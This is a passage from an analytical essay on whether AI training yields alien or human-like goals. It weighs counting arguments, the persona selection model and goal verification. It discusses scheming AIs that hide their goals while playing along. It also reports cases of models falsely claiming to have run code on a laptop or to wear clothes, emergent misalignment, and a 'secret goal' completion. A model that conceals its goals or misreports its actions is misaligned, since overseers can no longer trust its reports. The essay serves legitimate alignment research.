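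Supporters of counting can't settle which list of goals to use by choosing the most detailed one, which would separate goals that differ in any way, because another detail can always be added. As Carlsmith concedes in a footnote, the space of possible goals seems to be infinite, so it needs a measure rather than a count. Networks do have a most detailed list, because a computer can hold only finitely many settings of a network's weights, and the best defenders of counting have turned to counting networks instead.

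### What philosophers have done with the principle

*Principles of Indifference* (Eva 2019) reports that philosophers widely reject the principle because of these paradoxes, although some have tried to repair it. The disagreement matters here because the location of the mistake in the argument for alien goals depends on which diagnosis of the paradoxes is correct.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, blames the attempt to express ignorance as a probability. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), he argues that a completely ignorant person believes an outcome exactly as strongly as each of its parts. In the letters example, that person believes "it wants more of some letter" exactly as strongly as "it wants more of the letter K". Probabilities cannot represent this, because if each of the 26 letters has probability *p*, then "some letter" has probability 26*p*, which equals *p* only if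 *p* is zero.

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, gives a name to the error that follows. In the "inductive disjunctive fallacy", people take evidence that is neutral about each of many possibilities and turn it into strong support for the claim that one of them is true. The step from "its goal could be any of these" to "its goal is probably one of the alien ones" looks very much like this. But Norton's point applies in full only where ignorance is complete, and AI developers know a good deal about their data and methods. Someone who has evidence for a particular measure doesn't commit the fallacy by using it. (Other philosophers represent ignorance with a whole set of probabilities instead of a single one.)

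Roger White defends the principle by arguing that the developers were wrong to think their evidence symmetric under both ways of listing goals. Two possibilities are evidentially symmetric if the evidence gives no more reason to believe one than the other, and White assumes that if A is symmetric with B and B with C, then A is symmetric with C. When the developers listed goals by subject, they judged "letters" to be symmetric with "customers". When they listed goals by type, they judged "solving problems" to be symmetric with "letters". So "solving problems" must be symmetric with "customers", which means the same as "solving problems or winning approval". That is absurd, because there is more reason to believe the wider claim as long as approval remains a real possibility. This contradiction doesn't involve probabilities, so White concludes that the principle is not to blame. His critics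 reply that the evidence may give us no way to compare two possibilities, which is different from supporting them equally.

If White is right, the principle survives, but we cannot apply it to an AI's goals until someone shows for which list of possible goals the evidence favours none over any other. Nobody has shown this, so his defence does not rescue the counting argument.

White has also tried to use indifference to justify induction, which is expecting the future to resemble the past. *Fool Me Once* (2017) answers that in White's own test cases, indifference makes induction no better than random guessing. Suppose, for example, that you will draw ten balls, each black or white, and you give equal probability to all 1,024 possible sequences. After nine black balls, only two sequences remain, one ending in black and one in white, and they are still equally probable. If you start by giving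 every complete sequence equal probability, past draws never help you predict the next one.

In his book *Paradox Lost*, Michael Huemer keeps the principle of indifference but limits where it applies. If one variable explains another, the probabilities for the second have to come from those for the first, so the principle applies only to the more basic variable. If a factory sets the length of its cubes' edges with a dial, length explains volume and the answer is 1/2, but if it pours a measured amount of iron into each mould, volume explains length and the answer is 1/8. For an AI, the more basic variables are presumably its weights, data and training method. Huemer's rule therefore doesn't allow spreading probability evenly over goals unless goals are more basic than the rest of what the system does.

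### The argument that networks cannot learn to add

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two critics of AI pessimism, parody counting arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They use the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on examples it has not seen. A network that overfits gets its training examples right but fails on others, and it can fail in almost any way. There are therefore more networks that overfit than networks that do well on new examples, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

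Belrose and Pope quantify this using an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 problems to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function can be treated as a table that lists an answer for every pair. The number of tables that get all 992 training problems right has about 430 million digits, but only one of those tables adds every pair correctly. On problems outside the training set, the tables are right on average once in 19,999 tries. The fraction that gets more than half of those problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. A rough bound puts it below 1 divided by a number with 180 million digits. Yet networks trained on this task do learn to solve addition problems outside the training set.

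The count also predicts that bigger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions. But wider networks usually generalise better, provided researchers adjust the training settings to the width.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the useless functions, which answers the objection that these functions should not have been counted because networks cannot represent them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded classifiers for doing badly on data outside the training set. These classifiers were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing scores 50. The same kind of network scored 98.5 per cent after ordinary training. The bad networks also had weights similar to those of the good one. So training passes through a region full of bad solutions and ends at a good one.

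Daniel Bernoulli reasoned in much the same way about the planets in the 1730s, in a case that van Fraassen describes. The orbits of the six known planets all tilt within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. If chance had placed them, the probability of this would be (1/12)^6, or about three in ten million, so Bernoulli concluded that chance had not placed them. Belrose and Pope likewise assume an even spread over functions in order to reject it, because the trained network's function belongs to a set so small that a random draw can't have produced it.

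SE Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* brings a similar charge against the idea of a space of possible minds, comparing it with the creationist argument that working proteins are so rare, at one in 10 to the power of 150, that they could never arise. Evolution works from existing proteins. The proteins with which we see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so turning one into the other takes only a few changes. Developers likewise start from human data and earlier AI systems and look for improvements nearby. Gyges grants that an AI could still be as different from us as a crab is, or more so. The charge applies to people who infer the probability of doom from the size of the space. It applies less well to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about curiosity, which depends first on how human feelings came about and only then on how many other minds there could be.

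### Replies to the parody

Several readers complained that Belrose and Pope had refuted an argument that Carlsmith never endorsed. That is true of the strict version, but other people have used it, including the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu, whom Carlsmith cites. Hubinger once compared three kinds of well-behaved model to Jesus Christ, who has the right values himself, Martin Luther, who looks them up in the Bible, and Blaise Pascal, who behaves well for fear of punishment. He said there are far more Pascals because a Pascal can care about anything. Belrose and Pope also argue that the hazy version has the same defect. They say it too spreads roughly equal weight over a badly defined set of "ways", and that one could argue just as hazily that networks will overfit.

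Carlsmith replied that overfitting was reasonable to expect before anyone had looked. He imagines that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. Carlsmith would put a hefty probability on Chinese. He then learns that last week Bob went golfing when he could have chosen from a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting the options would have pointed him to a cinema, but he isn't sure that this should change his mind about the restaurant.

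He should change it somewhat. Suppose you start out undecided between two possibilities: Bob picks a venue at random from all the venues in town, or he picks a type of venue first, with each type equally likely as far as you know. Before you learn about the golf, your probability for a Chinese restaurant is about 62 per cent. Golf is nearly four times as likely if Bob picks the type first, so afterwards your probability for a Chinese restaurant falls to about 46 per cent.

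With neural networks, however, the surprise is far greater than in the golf example. If training drew at random from all the functions that fit the data, success at addition would be so improbable that seeing it once would almost refute the idea. Carlsmith's reply still supports a more modest agnosticism. Training strongly favors some kinds of function over others, and we don't know which kinds of goal it favors, so it would be rash to dismiss scheming. For the same reason, we shouldn't rule out alien goals, but this doesn't make them likely. Since what training favors matters more than how many goals are possible, a very long list of alien goals is little more evidence than a short one.

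One reader argued that overfitting was once a real problem that people had to learn to prevent, and that nobody has yet learned to prevent scheming. This is a fair reason not to be confident, but it is no reason to think alien goals are more likely than other goals.

The most effective reply is to count something else. Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, and said that he had always had in mind settings of a network's weights, or else programs written as strings of bits. This changes the result. Suppose a program has room for *N* bits and a certain function needs only *k* of them. The remaining *N* − *k* bits can be anything, so 2 to the power of *N* − *k* programs compute that function, and its share of the total is

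2^(*N* − *k*) / 2^*N* = 2^(−*k*).

Counting programs therefore amounts to favouring simple functions, and each extra bit a function needs halves its share of the count. Instructions for adding are short, whereas a program that memorised the 992 training answers would need about 14,000 bits for the answers alone. So the weighted count predicts that a network will learn to add, as networks do, and the parody does not apply to it.

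One of the commenters on the essay asked why counting goals still mattered if the weights decide the matter. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, you can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly every possible guess about the bias is wrong. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of one thing. He argued that a design with helpfulness as its goal has to specify that goal. A design that leaves the goal blank and pursues whatever happens to fill the blank is shorter, but its goal will almost never be helpfulness. In his view, if training picked the single simplest goal instead, that would be something like "blackness", which is no better for us.

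This shows that a simplicity measure could favour alien goals. Whether it does depends on how a real network would store a goal, and Carlsmith doubts that alien goals would be much simpler to store. Any capable model needs concepts such as honesty and human approval to understand the world, so it can adopt one as a goal just by pointing to it. If the model has 2 to the power of 50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them, a tiny part of a model with a trillion weights. A schemer must also work out that behaving well serves its real goal. If that takes ten steps of thought out of 10,000, the model loses 0.1 per cent of its time, which he guesses matters more than the bits a simpler goal would save. He offers this as a toy calculation, but if it is roughly right, alien goals get no great advantage from being simple.

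His calculation still leaves room for pessimism. If every concept is about equally easy to point to, the even spread returns, this time over the model's own concepts. Most of these would be human concepts, but they could still make alien goals, since few people want hydrogen or staples for their own sake. Carlsmith is sceptical that a model trained to collect gold coins would end up wanting hydrogen, because hydrogen never mattered in its training. That is a judgement about how training works, which counting possible goals cannot provide.

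Counting helps when there is a mechanism that makes the number of goals matter. In another of Carlsmith's arguments, training nudges a model towards whichever goal would earn top reward with the least change to its weights. By analogy, if there are a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones within ten miles of Bob's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. This argument is better than the strict one because it explains why the number matters. It can still fail, because all the Chinese restaurants might be in one distant neighbourhood. Likewise, earlier training may already have left the model close to the goal its developers intended.

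Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, made a related point in a 2024 memo inspired by Belrose and Pope's draft. He wrote that a sound argument would have to estimate what volume of the space of weights leads to scheming. This is much harder than counting functions, because it requires knowing how many ways a network can compute each function. He points out that Hubinger himself agrees that nobody understands that space well enough to do this. Turner therefore thinks the existing counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that ordinary training will produce schemers. He says he is not arguing that it's easy to make AI safe, and he worries about people who deliberately build autonomous agents.

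Turner is right that nobody has done the calculation, which is a reason to doubt any confident figure based on weighted counting. But this doesn't show what the result would be, so the reply about weights still works as a defence of the method, although the forecast lacks its main input.

### Whether friendly goals are rare on every list

In May 2026 a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, applied Bertrand's paradox to forecasts about superintelligence. The post compared a list of goals to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on a Mercator map, and a class of goals can likewise look enormous or tiny depending on how we reduce a complicated mind to a list.

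A commenter answered that this only moves the question up a level, to the choice of list. We may not know which list is right, but goals that are friendly to humans make up a tiny share of almost every list we might choose. Making them common would require building a lot of very specific information into the list. The commenter added that the author's reasoning would also leave us unsure whether a superintelligence will spend its time making anime cat-girls, when everyone is confident that it won't.

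The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection, and offered an analogy from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet real animals that intelligent commonly have legs, because natural selection did not pick sequences at random. The author thinks we don't know how hard it would be to set up a training process that similarly favours AIs that leave us alive.

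The commenter's claim is plausible for lists that spell out every detail of a goal. It is less plausible for lists that begin with kinds of goal, and in the customer example human-like goals made up at least half of two of the three lists. The claim is also about friendly goals, and some human goals, such as cruelty and vanity, are not friendly. So even if friendly goals were rare on every list, that would not show that most goals are alien.

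Training also supplies a great deal of specific information. The commenter guessed, for illustration, that a random network with superhuman abilities would have a one in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly. About 33,000 bits of selection in the right direction would overcome those odds. That many bits fit into a five-kilobyte file, while training data runs to trillions of words. Hardly anyone knows how much of that information bears on goals, and the commenter's own guesses reflect this uncertainty, with the chance of friendliness at around 20 per cent after pretraining and perhaps 50 per cent after post-training. The commenter agreed that nearly all the work lies in finding out what training does. The author allowed that counts give some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers really train these systems, which left the two close to agreement.

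### Are there goals to count?

Everyone so far has assumed that a trained system has a goal and could have had a different one. In some versions of the scheming story, an AI has an engine that pursues goals and a slot that holds the current goal. If you put paperclips in the slot, the engine will start making paperclips. Carlsmith describes this picture without relying on it. If it were accurate, Huemer's rule might permit spreading probability evenly over goals after all, because the contents of the slot would explain the behaviour.

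Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic in this way goal realism. They defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals summarises patterns of behaviour. A network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and it may or may not be useful to describe those habits as pursuing a goal. They add that a separate slot for goals would be inefficient, because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep a lot of information that is useless for its present task. Networks usually do better when developers train them as a whole for the task at hand.

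They argue that even a system with an explicit inner target need not be pursuing it. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for several surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest risk. If the program chose among more and more plans, it would find ones that fool the scorer, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers to cancel all surgery, as a system whose goal was to avoid lawsuits might.

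Belrose and Pope borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who attacked the theory of natural selection with a question about frogs. When a frog snaps at a fly, is it aiming at flies or at small black dots? In the frog's pond most black dots are flies, so both aims feed it equally well, and natural selection can't favor one over the other. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which one the frog is after, and he concluded that the theory was in trouble because it can't settle that fact. Belrose and Pope think this shows where goal realism leads. They follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in denying that the frog has a precise inner aim. Evolution only had to produce a frog that ate well where frogs live, and training only has to produce a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

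Carlsmith objects that some goals do explain behaviour in a stronger sense than this. For example, he buys a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York, and he has that aim in mind when he buys it. If advanced AIs plan as people do, with explicit aims, then their aims will explain what they do as well as ours do. But he grants that if AIs have goals only in a thin sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. Belrose later said that the essay was not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. Its attack on realism was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of indifference.

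Reductionism makes a forecast of alien goals harder to state, but not meaningless. If goals are patterns of behaviour, an alien goal is a pattern centred on something no human would see the point of, and the question is how the system will behave in situations its training did not cover. On Fodor's pond, the frog's behaviour fits both "it goes for flies" and "it goes for small dark things that move". But the frog will also snap at a small black dot moving across a screen, so the second description is better, whether or not the frog has an inner aim. Belrose and Pope's reassurance therefore depends on AIs staying in situations like those in training, but people are likely to use capable AIs in many situations that training did not cover.

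## The case that training on human text makes goals human-like

An AI's behaviour in situations its training did not cover depends on what it has already learned, and a language model learns most of what it knows from human writing. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope predicts that AI systems will occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, as humans do. He reasons that real data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible data. For example, almost every possible grid of coloured dots looks like static, yet cameras hardly ever produce static. He also expects AI systems to be more like us because they learn mostly from human writing.

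On this view, most of the initial probability should go to minds that training on human writing could produce, instead of being spread evenly over all possible minds. This takes into account how developers make the systems. But a model can learn about volcanoes from text without becoming like a volcano, so supporters of this view have to explain how predicting human writing could affect what a system pursues.

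### Concepts that come before motives

Carlsmith's explanation is that a model that predicts human writing has to learn very early what people mean by "honest" and "helpful". When post-training later strengthens whatever led to an approved answer, the model already has the concept of honesty, which can become part of what motivates it. Natural selection could not make genetic fitness a human goal in this way, because no creature had a concept of genetic fitness until recently. Carlsmith also points out that fairly basic training on human ratings has produced assistants that behave decently, and that their good behaviour carries over reasonably well to inputs somewhat unlike those in training.

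The usual objection is that a system can understand a value without holding it, as a detective can understand greed without being greedy. People who worry about AI sum this up as "the genie knows but doesn't care". Carlsmith accepts the distinction and claims only that early understanding makes it more likely that human concepts will shape a system's motives, without saying how much more likely. The model also learns early what flattery, revenge and staples are, so early understanding alone doesn't explain why it would end up wanting honesty rather than staples.

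Human writing has many characters who try to be honest or take revenge, but hardly any who want staples for their own sake. The persona account, according to which a chatbot is a character that a language model has learned to play, builds on this difference.

### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out the account in detail in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit the idea to earlier writers. They compare a base model to an author. In one of their examples, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write formally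 at work and casually to friends and still have one persona. A model that works out who is speaking can predict the next sentence more easily.

Developers can get a crude assistant from a base model by having it continue a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training then refines the model's picture of that character. When training strengthens an answer, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would have given it. In the purest version of this idea, which they think is somewhat too strong, training works like Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

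P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) × P(answers | character)

P(character) is the weight a character has after pretraining, and P(answers | character) is the chance that the character would give the answers that training approved. Suppose that honest helpers and schemers who are playing along would both give every approved answer. Post-training then leaves the ratio between their weights unchanged. If helpers had a thousand times the weight of all schemers combined after pretraining, they still do after post-training, however many strange goals we can imagine a schemer having.

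Some of the evidence comes from unexpected effects of training. Researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Both results make sense if the model is working out who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that training models only on third-person stories about human characters could give the Assistant those characters' traits, even though the stories gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like.

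AI assistants also sometimes talk as if they were human. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, and that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It is hard to think of a reward that would have taught the model to say this, but the claim isn't surprising if the model draws on characters who are mostly people.

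Researchers have also looked for these characters inside the networks. One pattern of activity that drives misbehaviour in GPT-4o after bad training is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening this pattern makes the misbehaviour worse, and weakening it reduces the misbehaviour. Another pattern, which distinguishes the Assistant in finished models, also exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple detectors read emotions from base models as accurately as from post-trained ones. This result is weaker support, since a system that understood emotions without having any would presumably pass the same test.

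Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may mostly find the parts of a network that are easiest to interpret, which would make their account look better supported than it is. Some behaviour also fits the account badly. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered yes in its private reasoning, began its reply with no, then apologised and changed its answer to yes. They attribute this to the model's limited skill at playing its character, much as an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a scientist who is wrong about it too. They may be right, but an account that can explain any strange act as the model playing its character badly is hard to refute. It would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance which strange acts they could not explain this way.

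### The actress

Yudkowsky and Soares think we can learn little from the character about the system that produces it. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from their book's online supplement, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a particular bar will say, without getting drunk herself. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would steer her away from drunkenness, because it would muddle her and she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. They argue that predicting many people is likewise different from being one of them, so we should not expect a network that predicts many people to become much like a person.

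Someone might reply that the easiest way to predict an angry person is to become a little angry yourself. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works for humans because they share a brain design and can use their own brains to model each other's, whereas a network has to learn about people from scratch. Even if a company trained a model to express only the kindest human sentiments, they say, "It wouldn't be real," because the kindness would be a mask over something unknown and not very human-like.

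Marks and colleagues agree that the model is very different from the character. But Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison to an actress assumes that the model has goals of its own apart from the character's, which they need to show. An actress has wishes of her own before she takes a part, whereas a network starts as random numbers, and pretraining adjusts it only to predict text better. If the network has goals apart from the character's, training must have put them there. Drunkenness is also a convenient example for their argument, because being drunk would make the actress perform worse, and it is less clear that being kind would.

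*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* discusses the actress comparison in a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. (A shoggoth is a tentacled monster that people in AI use to represent whatever is behind the mask.) Simplicia asks why the same reasoning doesn't show that a network can predict the answers to sums without being able to add. Doomimir replies that adding is only a matter of knowledge, whereas being nice takes more than knowing what nice people do. Simplicia says that it is enough for safety if the actress stays in character. Doomimir replies that a con man who returns your five dollars may only be hoping you will lend him more.

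Doomimir also points out that your beliefs about what your boss wants do not take control of your brain, so he sees no reason why an AI's model of a nice person should take control of the AI. Simplicia answers that this assumes an agent with its own purposes that consults the model of a nice person, and she sees no such agent in today's language models. Doomimir thinks this will change. He expects powerful systems to need a general ability to search for ways to reach any given goal, and training to push them towards it.

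Marks and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether a separate agent exists today. When Claude Opus 4.6 is asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continues as if the request were a line in a data file, much as a base model would. This counts against a hidden agent with steady aims of its own. But they also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem, which Claude likes, and a plan to poison a city's water, which it dislikes. The model completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result 1 per cent. Over many versions of this test, the base model typically gave about even odds.

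So Claude's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Perhaps the character's traits affect everything the model produces, or perhaps the model itself has acquired preferences. Either way, the preferences seen here are easy for a human to understand.

### Whether later training wears the human part away

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the character to survive post-training. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and it is probably easier for training to reuse the machinery for simulating characters than to build new machinery for pursuing goals. But networks with no pretraining have learned to play superhuman chess and Go from reward alone, so a system can pursue a goal without simulating anyone. Marks and colleagues think much heavier post-training will give this kind of agency more chance to develop, though their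 impression is that the account did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly scaled up post-training.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could predict what each person did in psychology experiments, using transcripts in which 208,021 people gave about 26 million responses. Base models did this better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gaps were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. In Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

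These results are evidence that models lose some human habits, but they do not measure goals. The gap was widest on language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the rules of thumb and biases that shape human decisions. A model that no longer makes human mistakes will predict people less well, whatever its goals. The loss also isn't inevitable, since a model given further training on some of the experiments predicted people better than before, even on tasks it had not been trained on.

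Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how that writing moves away from ordinary language. If training rewards only a correct final answer, the expected reward depends on the probability of that answer:

π(*y* | *x*) = Σ over *z* of π(*y* | *x*, *z*) π(*z* | *x*)

*x* is the question, *z* a chain of thought and *y* the correct answer. The sum runs over every possible chain of thought, so gibberish is as good as English if the right answer follows it. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training does not limit how far a model's language can drift, whereas training a model to imitate sample texts does. In their experiments, drift appeared mainly on new kinds of task that the base model could not already do. Separate training runs also drifted in different ways, even with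 the same starting model and data.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift from human language lowers the reward a model can reach. This doesn't necessarily mean that the best reasoners must become unintelligible, because the result partly reflects how they measure drift. Their measure grows without limit as the model's chance of writing something that people sometimes write falls to zero. If people get a question wrong one time in ten, a model that answers in perfect English will drift without limit as its own error rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can produce this effect, but they count those changes as drift too. Even a model whose reasoning did become unintelligible might keep the same goals, just as someone who starts taking notes in a private shorthand may want what she wanted before. The result matters more for verifying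 goals, because developers read models' chains of thought to find out what they are trying to do.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that the characters a model learns in pretraining persist in the finished assistant. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers extracted these directions from a model at various points in pretraining and found that they could still use them to steer the finished assistant towards the trait. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. The experiment shows that the mechanisms formed in pretraining still work when researchers activate them, but it cannot rule out that post-training also adds new ones.

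Marks and colleagues describe one way such machinery might work. Suppose developers reward an assistant for keeping users engaged, and the model learns to switch to another character whenever a user loses interest. The system as a whole would pursue the user's attention, even though every character could be recognisably human and none of them need care about holding it. That goal is still a familiar one, and Marks and colleagues expect that people could easily predict the goal of a simple mechanism like this from the training.

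### Human-like but not safe, familiar but strange inside

Human writing also contains many cruel, vain and power-hungry people. Marks and colleagues expect that, if the persona account is right, dangerous AI behaviour will come from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and that the Assistant may value things its developers never intended it to.

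Training on human text can even give a model alien goals, because people write stories about them. In one test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model took it from familiar stories about AI. The persona account is therefore weaker evidence for human-like goals than it first seems. The model learns that the Assistant is an AI, so fictional robots may influence it more than their small share of the text would suggest. Developers may be able to use this, since adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text has made the resulting assistants behave better, while adding descriptions of malign ones has made them behave worse.

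A system can also have familiar goals and compute in unfamiliar ways. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* describes networks that learned to add correctly as on a clock face, where 10 + 8 makes 6, using methods that children don't use. One kind placed the numbers around a circle and used trigonometry. Another found the point midway between the two numbers and worked out the answer from the line that point fell on.

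Carlsmith argues that we should judge whether an AI's motives are alien by its overall behaviour, since human behaviour also comes from a tangle of mechanisms. This is a good reason not to infer alien goals from strange computation alone. He concedes, though, that the less human-like an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in new cases.

### What language models changed about specifying values

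Long before chatbots, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI argued that human wishes are more complicated than they look, so a machine that granted one literally could defeat its purpose. Language models later turned out to be fairly good at judging what people would want, and Matthew Barnett, a critic of MIRI's position, argued that this should have changed minds there. He said MIRI's researchers had treated it as a major problem to specify a function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from worthless ones, and that developers could now come close with a short program that asks GPT-4 what is good. He did not claim that the researchers had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

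Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict human judgements. He thought the hard part was getting human values into its preferences, and that complex values make this harder because there is more to get in. He said better prediction helps with this about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine. Another sceptic observed that a program that dials a random phone number and asks a stranger what is good would also be short. Others answered that a stranger lacks the context for the decision, whereas a language model's grasp of values can be part of the system that decides.

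Defenders of MIRI's position also argued that preferences should be harder to instil than knowledge. If an AI has false beliefs about chemistry, its mistakes will expose them, and whatever corrects them will probably improve its other reasoning too. But an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi can be just as good at chemistry as one that wants to help us. Critics replied that training can penalise bad conduct as readily as wrong facts, and that the feedback can become more detailed as the system improves. The defenders answered that a scheming AI that wanted digits of pi would escape every penalty. This is true, but they still have to explain how a system that learned from human writing would come to want digits of pi.

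Language models have made it easier to specify goals. A developer can write "be honest" without defining honesty and rely on the model to apply the phrase to most cases roughly as people would. This weakens the first part of the argument from ignorance, but developers still cannot verify that a system holds the value it can describe. One participant in the debate asked those who say that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences how they know that it has none of its own. Someone replied that an exact emulation of a human brain would convince him that a machine cared about something, but that test does not help anyone examine a language model.

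## The case for making no forecast

Developers cannot verify an AI's goals. Some people take this as a sign that the goals are alien, because ordinary goals might have been confirmed by now. Others conclude that nobody should forecast either alien or human-like goals. Which view is right depends on how often verification would fail even if the goals were ordinary.

### What a failed check is worth

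Suppose researchers try to verify a system's goal and fail. Bayes' rule says how far this should change the odds that the goal is alien:

P(alien | fail) / P(human-like | fail) = [P(fail | alien) / P(fail | human-like)] × [P(alien) / P(human-like)]

The last fraction is the odds before the attempt. The one before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the failure is under each hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that you start at even odds and that verification would fail 95 per cent of the time for human-like goals and 99 per cent of the time for alien ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, and the failure raises the probability of an alien goal from 50 per cent to about 51. From the same starting odds, an observation five times as likely under alien goals as under human-like ones would raise it to about 83 per cent.

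If verification fails for 95 per cent of human-like goals, then even if it always fails for alien ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Someone who started with a 10 per cent probability that an AI's goals were alien would reach only about 10.5 per cent after a failed check. While checks nearly always fail, the result depends almost entirely on the starting probability.

Failing to discover an AI's goals gives us no evidence about what they are, with one exception. An AI that hides its goals will try to defeat the check, so failure is slightly more likely than with an honest AI. But people often hide ordinary goals, as an embezzling bookkeeper does, so concealment is better evidence that a goal is bad than that it is alien.

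Failure to verify an AI's goals would be stronger evidence that they are alien if the checks were better. If verification failed for only 20 per cent of human-like goals but 99 per cent of alien ones, the likelihood ratio would be about five. We would then have good reason to suspect a system that nobody could clear, because most systems with human-like goals would pass.

### Why checks fail for ordinary goals

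Even other people's goals can be hard to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn someone's preferences by observing her behaviour. Her behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and the machine can observe only the behaviour. If a woman keeps losing at chess to her young nephew, she may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants him to win.

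Armstrong and Mindermann describe what a person wants as a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns those scores into the person's behaviour π, including any biases and mistakes, so *p*(*R*) = π. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can pick a planner that produces π whatever the scores are.

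Suppose Ana takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it's dry. The obvious explanation is that she wants to stay dry and doesn't want to carry an umbrella she doesn't need. Armstrong and Mindermann's method gives three other explanations, which the table applies to a rainy day.

| What Ana wants | Score for taking the umbrella | Score for leaving it | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
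| To do exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest score |
| To do the opposite | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest score |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine |

In all three cases she takes the umbrella. On dry days the scores for the two actions swap and she leaves it at home. Watching her for longer wouldn't help tell the cases apart, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer can already predict everything she does.

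Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Ana's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three in the table add almost nothing to that description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible one is longer because it has to separate her wants from her mistakes. In another explanation of about the same length as the sensible one, she wants the opposite of everything and plans to get the opposite of what she wants. These results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

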